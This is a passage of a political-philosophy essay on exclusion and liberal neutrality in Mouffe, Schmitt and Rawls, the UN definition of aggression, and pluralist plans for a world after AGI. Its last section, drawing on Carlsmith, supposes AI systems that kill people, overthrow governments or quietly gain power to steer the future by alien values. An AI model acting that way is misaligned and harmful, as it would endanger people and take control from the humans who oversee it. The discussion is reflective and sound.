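*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) adapts her threshold, whether an opponent's legitimacy is recognised, to measure political language. The study used a language model to classify more than 17 million posts from German trending topics between April 2021 and July 2023. After correcting for the model's errors, it estimates that 32.7 percent of the posts antagonised somebody and 21.1 percent criticised somebody without antagonising them. Pournaki and Olbrich state that they are not measuring Mouffe's concepts directly. They code only words, whereas for Mouffe antagonism is a permanent possibility in human relations and may exist without being expressed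 in words. Their "criticism" category also covers only part of agonism, because it excludes personal disparagement, while Mouffe's adversaries may be as heated as they like provided they accept each other's right to take part.

The second departure affects how to read the main figure. The researchers count insults and ridicule as antagonising, so a post that calls a minister an idiot counts even if its author accepts her right to hold office. The share of posts that deny an opponent's legitimacy in Mouffe's sense is therefore probably lower than a third. The study's definition also causes problems when an opponent's legitimacy is itself in dispute. Left-leaning accounts antagonised the AfD more than any other party. Someone who argues soberly that the AfD threatens the constitution, as Germany's domestic intelligence service does, could fit the definition because he portrays the party as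 a threat.

### A party that accepts elections but not equal citizenship

A party might contest every election, accept defeat and renounce violence, but want to reserve full citizenship for people of one descent. For Mouffe, respecting elections would not be enough to make this party an adversary, because adversaries must also share an allegiance to liberty and equality.

The party can reply that it does believe in equality, and that it disagrees with the others only about who belongs to the people. If it wants the state to grant citizenship to fewer immigrants in future, Mouffe has little reason to call it an enemy. Every state has rules about this, and she regards the argument over who the people are as a central part of democratic politics. If it wants to take the vote away from existing citizens, it has to say that they never really belonged, which Schmitt's idea of democratic equality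 would allow. Mouffe's best answer is that liberal democracy combines a liberal and a democratic tradition, and that a party that uses the people's will to strip citizens of their rights keeps the democratic tradition but rejects the liberal one.

This is a fair answer to a party that would take away people's votes, but a less complete one to a party that would let everyone vote and restrict one group in other ways. In 2009, Swiss voters banned the building of new minarets, while Muslim citizens kept all their political rights. One could call the ban a narrow reading of religious liberty or a refusal of it to one faith. Mouffe's distinction helps citizens see what they are arguing about in such a case, but somebody still has to decide whether the proposal interprets a shared principle or denies it to one group.

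It is also unclear what should happen to a group that falls outside. According to Jones, Mouffe suggested in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent that groups that reject liberty and equality ought to be excluded. He could not tell whether she meant that other citizens should keep these groups' views out of public decisions or that the state should take away their rights. The first is roughly what Rawls proposes, and the second goes well beyond him. In *On the Political* (2005), she had said that an agonistic democracy excludes some demands because they challenge its basic institutions, not because they are evil. This gives a reason for exclusion but leaves open whether a party that makes such demands may stand for election.

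Jones's own answer is that a stable democracy can live with a small number of people who reject its principles, as the United States does with Amish and Hutterite communities, and that the state has grounds to act only when their numbers begin to undermine stability. This works for communities that want to be left alone, but less well for a party that wants to govern, because its numbers grow by the same lawful persuasion that other parties use. If the state waits until the party is large, it again faces the problem of late bans that arises under the German test of 2017.

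Mouffe's practical advice concerns the years before that point. In *On the Political* she criticises other European governments for responding with moral outrage when the Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000. She thinks that condemning such parties as evil lets their rivals avoid asking what the parties' voters want. Instead, she argues, the rivals should offer those voters a real choice about wages, housing and the power of large companies, so that they can express their anger democratically. A Rawlsian could follow this sensible advice. But some of the party's supporters may want the exclusion itself, and a better housing policy would not win them over.

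### Whether Mouffe repeats what she criticises

Mouffe treats adversaries' disagreements as legitimate only if the adversaries accept liberty and equality, much as Rawls requires citizens to accept free and equal citizenship. Jones notes that this opens her to a charge of "hypocrisy or contradiction", since she says that rational consensus is impossible and then asks for agreement on two principles. She answers that a conflictual consensus is thinner, because it requires allegiance to the principles and leaves their meaning open. But Rawls also expects rival liberal conceptions of justice, so the difference is one of degree.

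Mouffe's own theory also puts something beyond dispute. She writes that citizens of a liberal democracy may contest any particular limit on popular sovereignty, but not the idea that it is legitimate to set limits in the name of liberty. Fossen defines agonism as a theory that places no institution, procedure or principle beyond political contest. By that definition, Mouffe is less of an agonist than her reputation suggests.

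Mouffe can fairly deny the charge of hypocrisy, since she never promised a consensus without exclusion and says openly that the exclusion she defends is political. But her candour gives neither the excluded nor an undecided citizen a reason to prefer where she draws the line. She argued against Rawls that opposed principles of legitimacy cannot coexist in one state. A theocracy could expel its liberals for the same reason. Her argument may explain why regimes exclude their rivals, but it does not show that a liberal democracy is right to exclude theocrats and a theocracy wrong to exclude liberals.

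Cunningham Matamoros reports that Ferrara makes the same point. Ferrara argues that if every order is a hegemony, Mouffe cannot distinguish legitimate coercion from oppression. She then has no basis for criticising an existing order, because whatever replaces it will be another hegemony and may be worse.

Mouffe could answer that she values pluralism, and that an agonistic order leaves more room for it. Fossen finds this insufficient. He argues that she values pluralism about basic principles because it makes political contest possible, so she cannot then justify the contest by the value of pluralism. This is much like the circularity she found in Rawls's theory. Fossen adds that showing a consensus to rest on power does not discredit it unless one can also tell legitimate power from illegitimate. In his view, Mouffe and several other agonists are really motivated by a commitment to emancipation,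 meaning a continuing effort to expose and repair the harm that exclusion does. Liberals share that concern, so this kind of agonism challenges them by a standard they already accept.

Mouffe's text supports Fossen's reading. She objects to unlimited pluralism because it cannot separate differences that ought to exist from those that ought not, and she wants to challenge relations of subordination. These are moral judgments, and they give her the distinction she needs between the two kinds of exclusion. A theocracy that expels its liberals creates subordination, while a democracy that keeps theocrats from writing the criminal law prevents it.

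White (2022), in *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, thinks the missing norm makes Mouffe's version of agonism dangerous. He calls the position she shares with Schmitt "imperializing" because it implicitly puts defeating one's opponent above every other value. It gives no reason for someone who sees politics as a struggle between friends and enemies to hold back when democratic rules stand in the way, which he considers a serious fault at a time of militant white nationalism. The criticism is too harsh on Mouffe's stated position, since she asks adversaries to uphold each other's right to speak. But it is fair to her underlying theory, in which she claims to show that conflict is permanent but only assumes that people should restrain it.

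White proposes the moral equality of voice as the norm that agonists need. It combines their concern for difference and resistance with the idea of fairness in theories of justice. It would also help with the party in the example, which would disenfranchise citizens because of their descent. Opponents could say that the party denies those citizens an equal voice, without claiming that reason alone had drawn the line. The party's supporters would have voices too, so the norm would count against silencing them merely for their view. How far the state may go to stop them from winning would still be a matter of judgment.

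Once Mouffe accepts a norm of this kind, she is close to Larmore, and they differ mostly over how settled the line should be. Two American agonists whom White regards as more moderate than Mouffe have thought more about what a democracy owes to those on the wrong side of that line. Wrocławski quotes Bonnie Honig's remark that every political settlement "generates remainders", however progressive it is, and discusses William Connolly's idea that any order involves some "necessary injustices". Neither Honig nor Connolly concludes that all orders are equally bad. A majority that keeps the descent party's programme out of the law may be entirely right to do so, but may still have to ask whether the party's voters had other complaints that nobody else would hear.

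## The charge of disguised neutrality, premise by premise

Schmitt's problem of the equal chance and Mouffe's dispute with Rawls lead to the same accusation, that liberals take a side while claiming not to. Neither author sets it out step by step, but the core they share amounts to this argument:

1. Every political order excludes someone.
2. No rule applies itself, so someone has to decide who falls under it.
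3. The rule rests on values that the excluded reject.
4. So exclusion is a political decision.
5. Liberals present it as neutral.
6. So their neutrality is a disguise.

Schmitt and Mouffe would explain these sentences differently. For Schmitt, the people whom a political order excludes are in the end its enemies, and the person who decides is the sovereign. Mouffe thinks that every "we" needs some "them", who need not be enemies, and that a hegemony can draw the line without anyone in particular deciding on it.

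The word "political" also changes meaning. A city that refuses to fund a school because it teaches girls less mathematics than boys has made a political decision in Mouffe's sense, since it has used power to draw a line that others would draw elsewhere. The decision is not political in Schmitt's sense, because nobody involved expects to kill or die over it. Proving Mouffe's claim about liberal exclusions therefore does not show that liberals have enemies in Schmitt's sense.

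### What an order can exclude

An order can forbid an act without excluding those who commit it. The United Nations forbids its members to attack one another, and its Charter allows the General Assembly to expel a persistent offender if the Security Council recommends it, but the Assembly has never expelled a member. In October 1974 ten of the Council's fifteen members voted to recommend expelling South Africa, largely over apartheid, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the resolution. A government that breaks the rule against aggression normally keeps its ambassador and its vote, so it is far from being the outlaw of humanity that Schmitt described.

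Excluding a group also need not make it an enemy. Van de Wall begins his study of neutrality with a 1973 declaration in which the nine members of the European Community defined "the European identity" by representative democracy, the rule of law, social justice and human rights. They added that European unification "is not directed against anyone". Greece, Spain and Portugal were dictatorships at the time and could not have joined. All three became democracies and were members by 1986. But the Community rejected Morocco's 1987 application because Morocco was not a European country.

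Van de Wall asks where Europe ends if its values are meant for everybody. Those values explain why Franco's Spain had to wait, but not Morocco's case, where the Community relied on an older idea of who belonged. This supports Mouffe's view that universal principles never fully determine who "we" are, but not Schmitt's stronger view, because the Community was not preparing to fight either country.

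### Deciding under a rule

Schmitt is right that a rule cannot apply itself. A law against "preparing to abolish religious freedom" does not specify who is doing so. But in *Political Theology* he draws a much stronger conclusion: "Looked at normatively, the decision emanates from nothingness."

Schmitt shows that somebody must make the final decision, but he then treats that decision as if it were the rule. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified this mistake in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he compares a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final even if it is wrong, but the players can still say it is wrong because he was supposed to apply a scoring rule. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so he can never make a mistake.

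Schmitt once held a view close to Hart's. In *Statute and Judgment* (1912), he proposed that a judge's decision is correct if another judge with the usual legal training would have decided the same way. The test works only in what he later called a normal situation, but many exclusions happen in normal situations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the sovereign of Schmitt's later theory must respond to prevailing attitudes when he decides what counts as an emergency, since he could hardly suspend the law without the support of a large and powerful constituency. This gives little protection to an unpopular minority, which needs limits on his power that hold even when most people are against it.

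Two honest officials might read the doctrine and council records of the movement in the earlier example and disagree about whether it is preparing to close other houses of worship, but neither could sensibly conclude that the Quakers are. The rule therefore leaves officials some discretion. The more it requires them to predict what a group will do, rather than judge what it has already done, the more discretion they have.

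### Laws against conduct and laws against a creed

This is one reason why liberals prefer to exclude people for what they do rather than for what they believe. The state could outlaw the movement for believing that leaving the faith should be a crime, or it could make it a crime for anyone to punish a person for leaving a religion. The second law applies to every faith, and the movement's members may go on believing and preaching as before.

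American law on polygamy moved from restricting conduct to penalising belief. In 1862 Congress banned plural marriage in the territories, where Mormons practised it. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), reasoning that laws may interfere with religious practices but not with religious belief. In the 1880s the Idaho Territory required voters to swear that they did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy, which took the vote from members of the Mormon church whether or not they practised it. A court convicted Samuel Davis, a Mormon, of conspiring to register voters on false oaths. The prosecution did not need to show that he had more than one wife, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1890.

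A critic can reply that the ban on conduct was already partisan. The Court in *Reynolds* remarked that polygamy had always been "odious among the northern and western nations of Europe", which treats the customs of some peoples as the standard. Nearly everyone the ban affected belonged to one church. Its general wording alone therefore does little to show that it was neutral.

Courts can sometimes see through such wording. In 1987 the city of Hialeah, Florida, passed ordinances against the ritual killing of animals after a Santería church, whose worship includes animal sacrifice, announced that it would open there. The ordinances were worded in terms of conduct and cruelty, but residents could still hunt, fish, poison rats and slaughter animals for kosher meat. The Supreme Court struck the ordinances down in 1993. It compared the killing the city banned with the killing it allowed, and found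 that the ban applied to almost nobody but the church's members. Anyone can apply this test to a rule that is supposedly about conduct, including a rule against aggression.

The harder objection concerns a religion that commands the act the law forbids. If the movement's members believe God requires them to punish people who leave, a law against that punishment forbids part of their religion. Schmitt would say such a law negates their way of life, and the members might agree.

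The law does take a side against them, but the burdens are unequal. A member who may not punish people for leaving can still pray, marry, eat and raise his children as his faith tells him, while a former member imprisoned for apostasy can do very little that his own convictions require. One can see this difference without thinking the former member's beliefs are better. The law is partisan about coercion, which is much narrower than being partisan about religion.

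It works only as long as "coercion" keeps a fairly definite meaning. A church coerces people if it beats them for leaving, but not if it asks them to stay. The case is harder if the church owns most of the housing in town and rents only to believers. Deciding whether that is coercion requires the kind of judgment that a rule about conduct was supposed to reduce.

### Reasons that the excluded refuse

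The movement will reject the argument about unequal burdens. Its members may say that eternal punishment outweighs any number of years in prison, so a state that lets people leave is cruel to them. Mouffe takes such refusals as evidence that supposedly impartial reasons belong to one side.

But a reason can be impartial even though some people reject it. A referee's reason for awarding a penalty is impartial if he would have awarded it to either team for the same foul, even though the team that conceded it seldom agrees. Whether the players accept the reason is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the players themselves.

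Liberals often apply this idea by asking people to imagine changing places. Most members of the movement would protest if a rival faith won power and locked them up for leaving it, so they already accept the liberal's reason when it protects them. A few would not. A consistent believer might say he would want somebody to force him back if he ever fell into error.

The philosopher R. M. Hare discussed such people in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and called them fanatics. His example is a Nazi who sincerely agrees that if he turned out to be a Jew, he too should die. Hare admitted that his method of moral argument could not move this person, and he took comfort in thinking there are very few like him. A state may be right to stop him, but it can no longer claim to hold him to a principle he shares.

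Mouffe's suspicion is therefore a useful warning, because any government can call its reasons impartial and treat every refusal as proof that its opponents are unreasonable. A government that does this should have to state its reason without naming the group and say what would happen if its own supporters did the same thing.

### Liberals who admit to taking a side

In his foreword to Schmitt's *The Concept of the Political*, Tracy Strong plays on the joke that a liberal cannot take his own side in an argument. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus wants liberals to defend their own side. His *Legality and Legitimacy* (1997) compares Schmitt with Kelsen and with Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist who argued against Schmitt in the Prussian case of 1932. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dyzenhaus argues that Rawls's political liberalism is vulnerable to Schmitt's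 attack because Rawls is unwilling to base it explicitly on a liberal conception of the good.

The movement illustrates the weakness. Rawls avoids saying that a freely chosen life is better than an obedient one, so he has little to tell people who reject free and equal citizenship. A liberal who follows Dyzenhaus could argue that they are wrong about how people should live.

The charge of disguise does not apply to this liberal, since she has not claimed to be neutral. Schmitt might even respect her for knowing which side she is on. He could still say that she has made a political decision, but she would probably agree and say it was the right one.

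But if the state is honest with its enemies and declares that a self-directed life is the best kind, it takes a side against many of its loyal citizens as well as against the movement. A Carmelite nun who has vowed obedience, or an Orthodox Jew who regards his duties as given and not chosen, may obey every law and threaten nobody, yet the state would be telling them that they live badly. Rawls's reticence protects them from that judgement.

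Larmore's version of liberalism avoids most of this problem, because his principle of respect for persons does not rank citizens' ways of life. Anyone who thinks salvation infinitely more important than freedom will still disagree with the principle, but the nun can accept it, and so can liberals who think her vow a mistake. Dyzenhaus is right that liberals should admit their commitments, though these may amount to less than a full conception of the good.

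### Whether Schmitt's concepts are weapons too

Schmitt suspects claims to neutrality because he thinks all political concepts "have a polemical meaning", so that nobody can understand words such as "state", "sovereignty" or "neutral state" without knowing whom they are meant to fight. In his day Germans argued about whether to call their payments to the Allies "reparations" or "tribute". "Reparations" sounded more legal and peaceful, and Schmitt thought this made it the more political word, because it condemned the loser while appearing only to describe a debt. He adds in a footnote that calling one's opponent political and oneself scientific, just or neutral is "a typical and unusually intensive way of pursuing politics".

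But Schmitt does this himself when he claims only to describe how things are. If all political concepts are weapons, then so are "enemy" and "sovereign", which he used against the League of Nations and against lawyers such as Kelsen. If his own concepts are an exception, he needs to explain why nobody else's can be.

Schmitt's best reply is that a word can be a weapon and still fit the facts. In one of his own examples, the German emperor made payments to the Turkish sultan, which the emperor called a "pension" and the sultan called "tribute". Schmitt reports Bodin's observation that most such pensions pay the supposed protector himself not to invade. Bodin, an outsider to the quarrel, explained what the money was for better than either ruler's word did. Similarly, "reparations" implies that Germany had done wrong, and people can examine whether it had. But liberals can then give the same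 reply, since showing that they use "neutral" as a weapon does not settle whether a particular rule is neutral.

Schmitt's plan for international order resembles what he attacks even more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a legitimate order must have room for many political communities with different identities. They can coexist if each is tied to its own territory and stays out of the others' internal affairs. Powers with universal missions, whether liberal or communist, cannot accept this division, so the others must restrain them. Schmitt proposes a common rule for many ways of life, with an exception for those who would spread theirs. A committed communist would say that the rule is already biased against him, and by Schmitt's own reasoning he would be right.

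### The UN definition of aggression

Diplomats spent about fifty years trying to write a rule that identifies an aggressor by its conduct. According to *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 note by the British international lawyer Wilmshurst, the League of Nations failed to agree on one. The drafters of the UN Charter rejected proposals for a definition in 1945. In 1950 the Soviet Union proposed defining the attacker as the first state to commit any of a list of acts. The expert who studied the question for the UN's International Law Commission concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Three special committees then failed to agree on a text before a fourth succeeded.

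The UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression* (1974), which the Assembly adopted by consensus as part of Resolution 3314, defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 3 lists acts that qualify, "regardless of a declaration of war":

- invading, attacking, occupying or annexing another state's territory;
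- bombarding it;
- blockading its ports or coasts;
- attacking its land, sea or air forces;
- keeping troops in a country in breach of the agreement that let them in;
- lending territory to another state for an attack on a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries whose attacks are as grave as the other acts.

Under Article 5, no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression. The list does not distinguish between democratic and theocratic attackers, so on paper it excludes conduct rather than creeds.

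The drafting record gives the critics some support, because it shows states bargaining over whose conduct the Definition would cover. Landlocked states wanted the clause on blockades to cover closing their routes to the sea. Wilmshurst reports that they got only a note in a committee report, which said that the Definition did not justify such closures. Coastal states worried that stopping foreign fishing boats might count as attacking a fleet, and they also got a note. The hardest clause concerned armed bands, and the drafters agreed on it only by narrowing earlier proposals that covered organising and supporting such groups.

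Article 7 shows the influence of the many former colonies among the UN's members. It says that nothing in the Definition prejudices the right of peoples "under colonial and racist regimes" to struggle for independence and to receive support. It does not say whether support includes weapons. When India took Goa from Portugal by force in 1961, Indian diplomats argued that ending colonial rule was not aggression, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling on India to withdraw.

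The Definition also doesn't settle whether a particular use of force is aggression. Under Article 2, using force first in breach of the Charter is only "prima facie evidence" of aggression, meaning evidence that suffices unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may decide against a finding of aggression because of other circumstances, such as the small scale of the attack. Under Article 4, it may also find aggression in acts that are not on the Definition's list. Under Article 39 of the Charter, printed in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, the Council decides whether there has been a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A finding needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it.

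Kelsen's theory had trouble with Schmitt's question of who decides, but here the text gives the decision to the Security Council, where five states can protect themselves and their friends. The Council has used this power sparingly. In a written answer, the British government said that the Council had never yet found that an act of aggression had taken place (Hansard 1967). That period includes the Soviet invasion of Hungary and the Anglo-French attack on Egypt, both in 1956. Wilmshurst says that since 1974 the Council has rarely if ever used the Definition as the guide it was meant to be.

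The veto still works in the same way. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that vetoes in recent years have blocked resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and for an end to the war that American and Israeli strikes on Iran set off in February 2026. China and Russia cast the latest veto, against a sanctions panel on Iran that the United States supported. An opinion article in The National (2026) concludes that, in practice, the interests of the five permanent members determine what counts as a threat.

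That is right about what the Council fails to condemn, but it overstates the permanent members' power over what the Council does condemn. Schmitt feared that a great power would call its enemy an aggressor in everyone's name. A permanent member cannot do that alone, since it needs eight other votes and the other four permanent members must at least stand aside. The United States stood aside in October 1985, three days after Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 573 (1985)* condemned "the act of armed aggression" and said that Tunisia had a right to reparations. Fourteen members voted for it, and the United States, which had at first defended the raid, abstained. A US veto would have blocked the resolution, but it would not have changed the fact that Israel had bombed Tunisia, for which Israel had claimed responsibility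 at once.

Other bodies can apply the Definition without the Council's permission. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over American support for the Contra rebels. In 1986 the Court held that the Definition's clause on armed bands reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and it used the clause in rejecting the American claim of collective self-defence. The United States refused to comply with the judgment and vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to do so. Judges sometimes avoid the word "aggression" too. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Congo but did not call this aggression, although the Definition plainly allowed it to, and two of its own judges criticised the omission.

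In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed the Council's resolution on the invasion. Within a week the General Assembly, citing the 1974 Definition, voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression. The vote could not stop the invasion, but it shows that the veto controls what the Council does and has much less effect on what other governments can recognise as aggression. Schmitt's argument tends to conflate the two.

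Russia's response counts against another part of the charge. President Putin claimed to be acting in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter rather than rejecting the rule against aggression. Governments that break the rule nearly always deny it, and many of them helped to write it. The Soviet Union, which had pressed for a definition of aggression since 1950, invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 while the fourth committee was working on one. The Islamic State, which rejected the whole system of separate states, fits the critics' description much better, but it is unusual.

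There is not much of a disguise, either. The Charter names the five permanent members, and the Definition openly allows the Council to decline to find aggression. A government that calls the Council an impartial judge misdescribes it, as anyone can show by quoting the Charter. The unfairness lies in who escapes judgment, and it would remain even if every diplomat described the Council accurately.

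### What each step earns

| Step | How much of it survives |
|---|---|
| Every order excludes someone. | True if it means that every order forbids some acts or has non-members. Neither author shows that every order must have an enemy. |
| No rule applies itself, so someone decides. | True. It proves that officials have some discretion, and more of it over forecasts than over past acts. It does not prove that the rule leaves them free. |
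| The rule rests on values that the excluded reject. | True of theocrats and Hare's fanatics. Most governments accused of aggression claim to have kept the rule. A refusal does not show that the reason is partial. |
| So exclusion is a political decision. | It follows in Mouffe's sense. In Schmitt's sense it holds only where groups are prepared to fight. |
| Liberals present it as neutral. | True of some liberals. Larmore and Dyzenhaus do not, and many others claim neutrality only among those who keep the common rules. |
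| So their neutrality is a disguise. | False as a general claim. True of particular laws, such as Hialeah's, that use general words to single out one group. |

The argument does support the weaker conclusion that no order can be neutral between people who accept its basic rules and people who would abolish them, and that the officials who apply those rules have interests of their own. The rules may still be impartial in the narrower sense that officials treat the same conduct alike, whoever engages in it. The critics have given liberals good reason to prove this case by case, starting with cases in which the suspect is an ally or the judge himself.

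## Where pluralist plans for a world after AGI draw their line

The Security Council often cannot stop an aggressor even when everyone can see who it is. An institution that controlled AGI might be able to, and several writers have asked what it should forbid so that many communities with different values can live side by side. They disagree about how much a community must do before others may act against it. On the narrowest view, it must use force or prepare to, while on the widest, it may be enough that its ideas spread faster than other communities can resist.

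### Force and persuasion in Nozick's meta-utopia

Most of these plans follow a model from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to be the best for all of them. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes him as saying that the world he would most like to live in "will not be precisely the one you would choose".

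Nozick imagines that anyone could create a world by thinking of it, and that the people in it could do the same and move out. Such a world would last only if none of its inhabitants could think of another they would rather live in. Real people cannot create worlds this way, and real communities invade one another and hide the alternatives from their members. Nozick thinks the nearest real equivalent is a framework, which he calls a meta-utopia, where anyone may found, join or leave a community but nobody may impose one on others. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum*, quotes his conclusion that the framework "is equivalent to the minimal state", meaning a state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick had already argued that no larger state is legitimate. According to Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, he also wanted to show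 that such a small state could inspire people.

Communities inside the framework may be as strict as their members will accept. They may ban books or regulate sex in ways that Nozick would condemn from a national government, because members have agreed to the rules and can go elsewhere. But he also thinks a free system would let someone give up the right to leave by selling himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree.

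Nozick sorts utopians by what they would do to everybody else. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who like it. Missionary utopians want everyone to live in one kind of community, but will only try to persuade them. Imperialistic utopians favour "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community", a phrase Borders quotes in *Subversive Innovation*. Nozick expects the first two groups to support the framework, although missionaries will not care much for its variety. He expects imperialistic utopians to oppose it as long as anybody disagrees with them, and remarks that one cannot satisfy everybody. Missionaries are therefore welcome even if they hope to convert everyone.

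He does not say in that chapter what to do about people who believe in forcing others but have not yet tried. An earlier chapter, on pre-emptive attack, suggests an answer. He tentatively proposes that nobody may prohibit an act that would cause harm only if someone later made another major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. In the example of the militant religious movement, this would protect the sermons and the council seats, but not members who stored weapons to use in closing the other houses of worship.

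Borders uses the label much more freely. He thinks most people who take an interest in politics are imperialistic utopians, even in the United States, though he admits that his evidence, the media, is anecdotal. If he is right, Nozick's framework could not exclude people for holding imperialistic opinions without losing most of its voters. It could only stop them from acting on those opinions outside their own communities.

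A central authority would have to judge when they had done so. Nozick would have it prevent some communities from invading and seizing others, and settle disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully themselves. He leaves its form open. He says he has nothing special to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances as ways to control a body strong enough to do this.

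Nozick defends the minimal state against the charge that it is "nonneutral". He says a law against rape may benefit women more than men, but it would be absurd to call it sexist, since there is an independent reason for it. Anyone who calls the minimal state partial must therefore first ask whether its rules have such a justification. Nozick still held to a small set of enforceable rules at the end of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his 2001 view that a society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", meaning rights against interference.

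### Exit and influence in the Archipelago

Nozick wrote about a page on the duties of his central authority. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a similar body far more to do in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social-justice activists, followers of Ayn Rand and people who want nobody to bring doughnuts to work all found communities under their own charters. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, to keep the peace among them.

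Every community contributes to UniGov's army, which UniGov uses against any community that invades another. It also acts against other harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten to destroy someone else's island. Its third duty is to prevent what Alexander calls memetic contamination, the unwanted spread of ideas. Each community decides how much contact it has with the rest, and if it wants no television, nobody may import one.

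UniGov's most important task concerns children, who did not choose the charter they live under. It imposes strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to tell its children about the other communities. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free flight out from a UniGov embassy. If a community stops someone from leaving or threatens their family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander's tone here is playful, but he means exit to be the one right that no community can take away.

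The militant movement would like some of this, since it could have its own island and allow no other house of worship there. But it could not make leaving the faith a crime, and UniGov would attack it for trying. In the Archipelago, its missionaries could also approach only communities that have agreed to hear them, whereas Nozick's framework lets them try to persuade anyone.

Alexander would not exclude anyone for a belief. He accepts that white separatists could have their own communities, provided that a strong central government stopped them from hurting others. He says the rival communities are enemies only in the way that Democrats and Republicans are, and are proud to belong to the same whole. They resemble what Mouffe calls adversaries, but they share a loyalty to the Archipelago rather than an allegiance to liberty and equality. But Alexander also calls it the "Archipelago of Civilized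 Communities" and describes it as the standard-bearer of civilization against a barbaric outside world. He does not say who lives in that outside world or what makes them barbarians.

He makes the strongest claim to neutrality of any of these writers. He thinks liberalism works only if all sides can see a neutral principle that does not let one philosophy judge the others, which rules out the Bible or one of Rand's novels. He thinks the current principle, that people may do as they like unless they harm others, breaks down once "harm" includes damage to the moral fabric of society, because everyone can accuse everyone else of that. He would let people settle those quarrels by moving to a community that shares their view. He describes UniGov's capital as a neutral option for people who don't want any particular community, and its compulsory lessons, which UniGov writes, as a basic, "non-brainwashed"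 view of the world.

Alexander calls the Archipelago a pure case to compare the real world with. He knows there is no empty land, and that very few Americans move to Canada over politics even though it's fairly easy. AI might change some of this, but it would also raise new problems about exit. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that exit rights need a higher authority that can overrule any community, and that nobody can leave that authority. It adds that someone could design digital minds that never want to leave their community, however badly their lives go. The authority would then have to decide what kinds of minds anyone may create.

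### Aggressors and people who merely want other things

AI systems could be among the groups that a pluralist order has to admit or exclude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI made famous by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone to use their atoms.

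Carlsmith argues that this story conflates two fears. The first is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. An AI that did any of this would be an aggressor, and the ordinary morality of self-defence would let people do things to it that they otherwise could not, including killing it where this is necessary and proportionate. The second fear is that AI systems will gain power and steer the future by values that are not ours, so that it contains almost nothing worthwhile. He thinks this fear is much harder to fit into liberal ethics.

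To consider it alone, he imagines a society much like ours with one extra group in it, the humans who like paperclips. The group appeared in the 1960s and has grown since. Its members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and their one oddity is that they spend most of their own money making paperclips, which they stack neatly in garages and back yards. He says a liberal has no more complaint against them than against people who collect stamps or listen to noise music.

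He then supposes that they are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everybody else. They break no laws and cheat nobody, and they make other people richer and healthier. But their numbers, wealth and influence keep growing until they are on course to hold more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith also stipulates that they will certainly keep respecting other people's rights. Everyone else will live safely, with far more resources than anyone has today, while the rest of the reachable universe becomes paperclips.

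He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste but wouldn't make the group an aggressor. It is more like one country racing another to settle empty territory than like an invasion. In a footnote, he says the territory must be truly empty and admits that the comparison is not far from colonialism. He would allow people to compete with the paperclip-makers for influence, but without the kind of violence and coercion that aggression can justify. He argues that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking for either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values.

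The example depends on a political system that lets one group become this powerful, and another footnote in *Being nicer than Clippy* sets that problem aside. Actual governments tax large fortunes, break up monopolies and limit campaign spending, often against people who have broken no law. Carlsmith asks whether one could tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor people who prefer staples, but doesn't answer. Much of the dispute about a law-abiding dominant group would be about such measures, which are coercive but far from war.

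Carlsmith's test concerns boundaries, such as those around a person's body, property and private life. A preference is "meddling" if it is about what other people do inside their own boundaries. A traveller who woke up among peaceful aliens that made only paperclips should mostly leave them alone, however dull he found them. But boundaries do not protect everything that happens behind them. Carlsmith would still exclude would-be murderers, sadists who want to use their back yards as torture chambers, and people who demand the right to own suffering slaves. Sadists and slave-owners may never trouble their neighbours, so the reason to exclude them is the harm to their victims inside. He extends the test to digital minds, which people may soon be able to abuse on a home computer.

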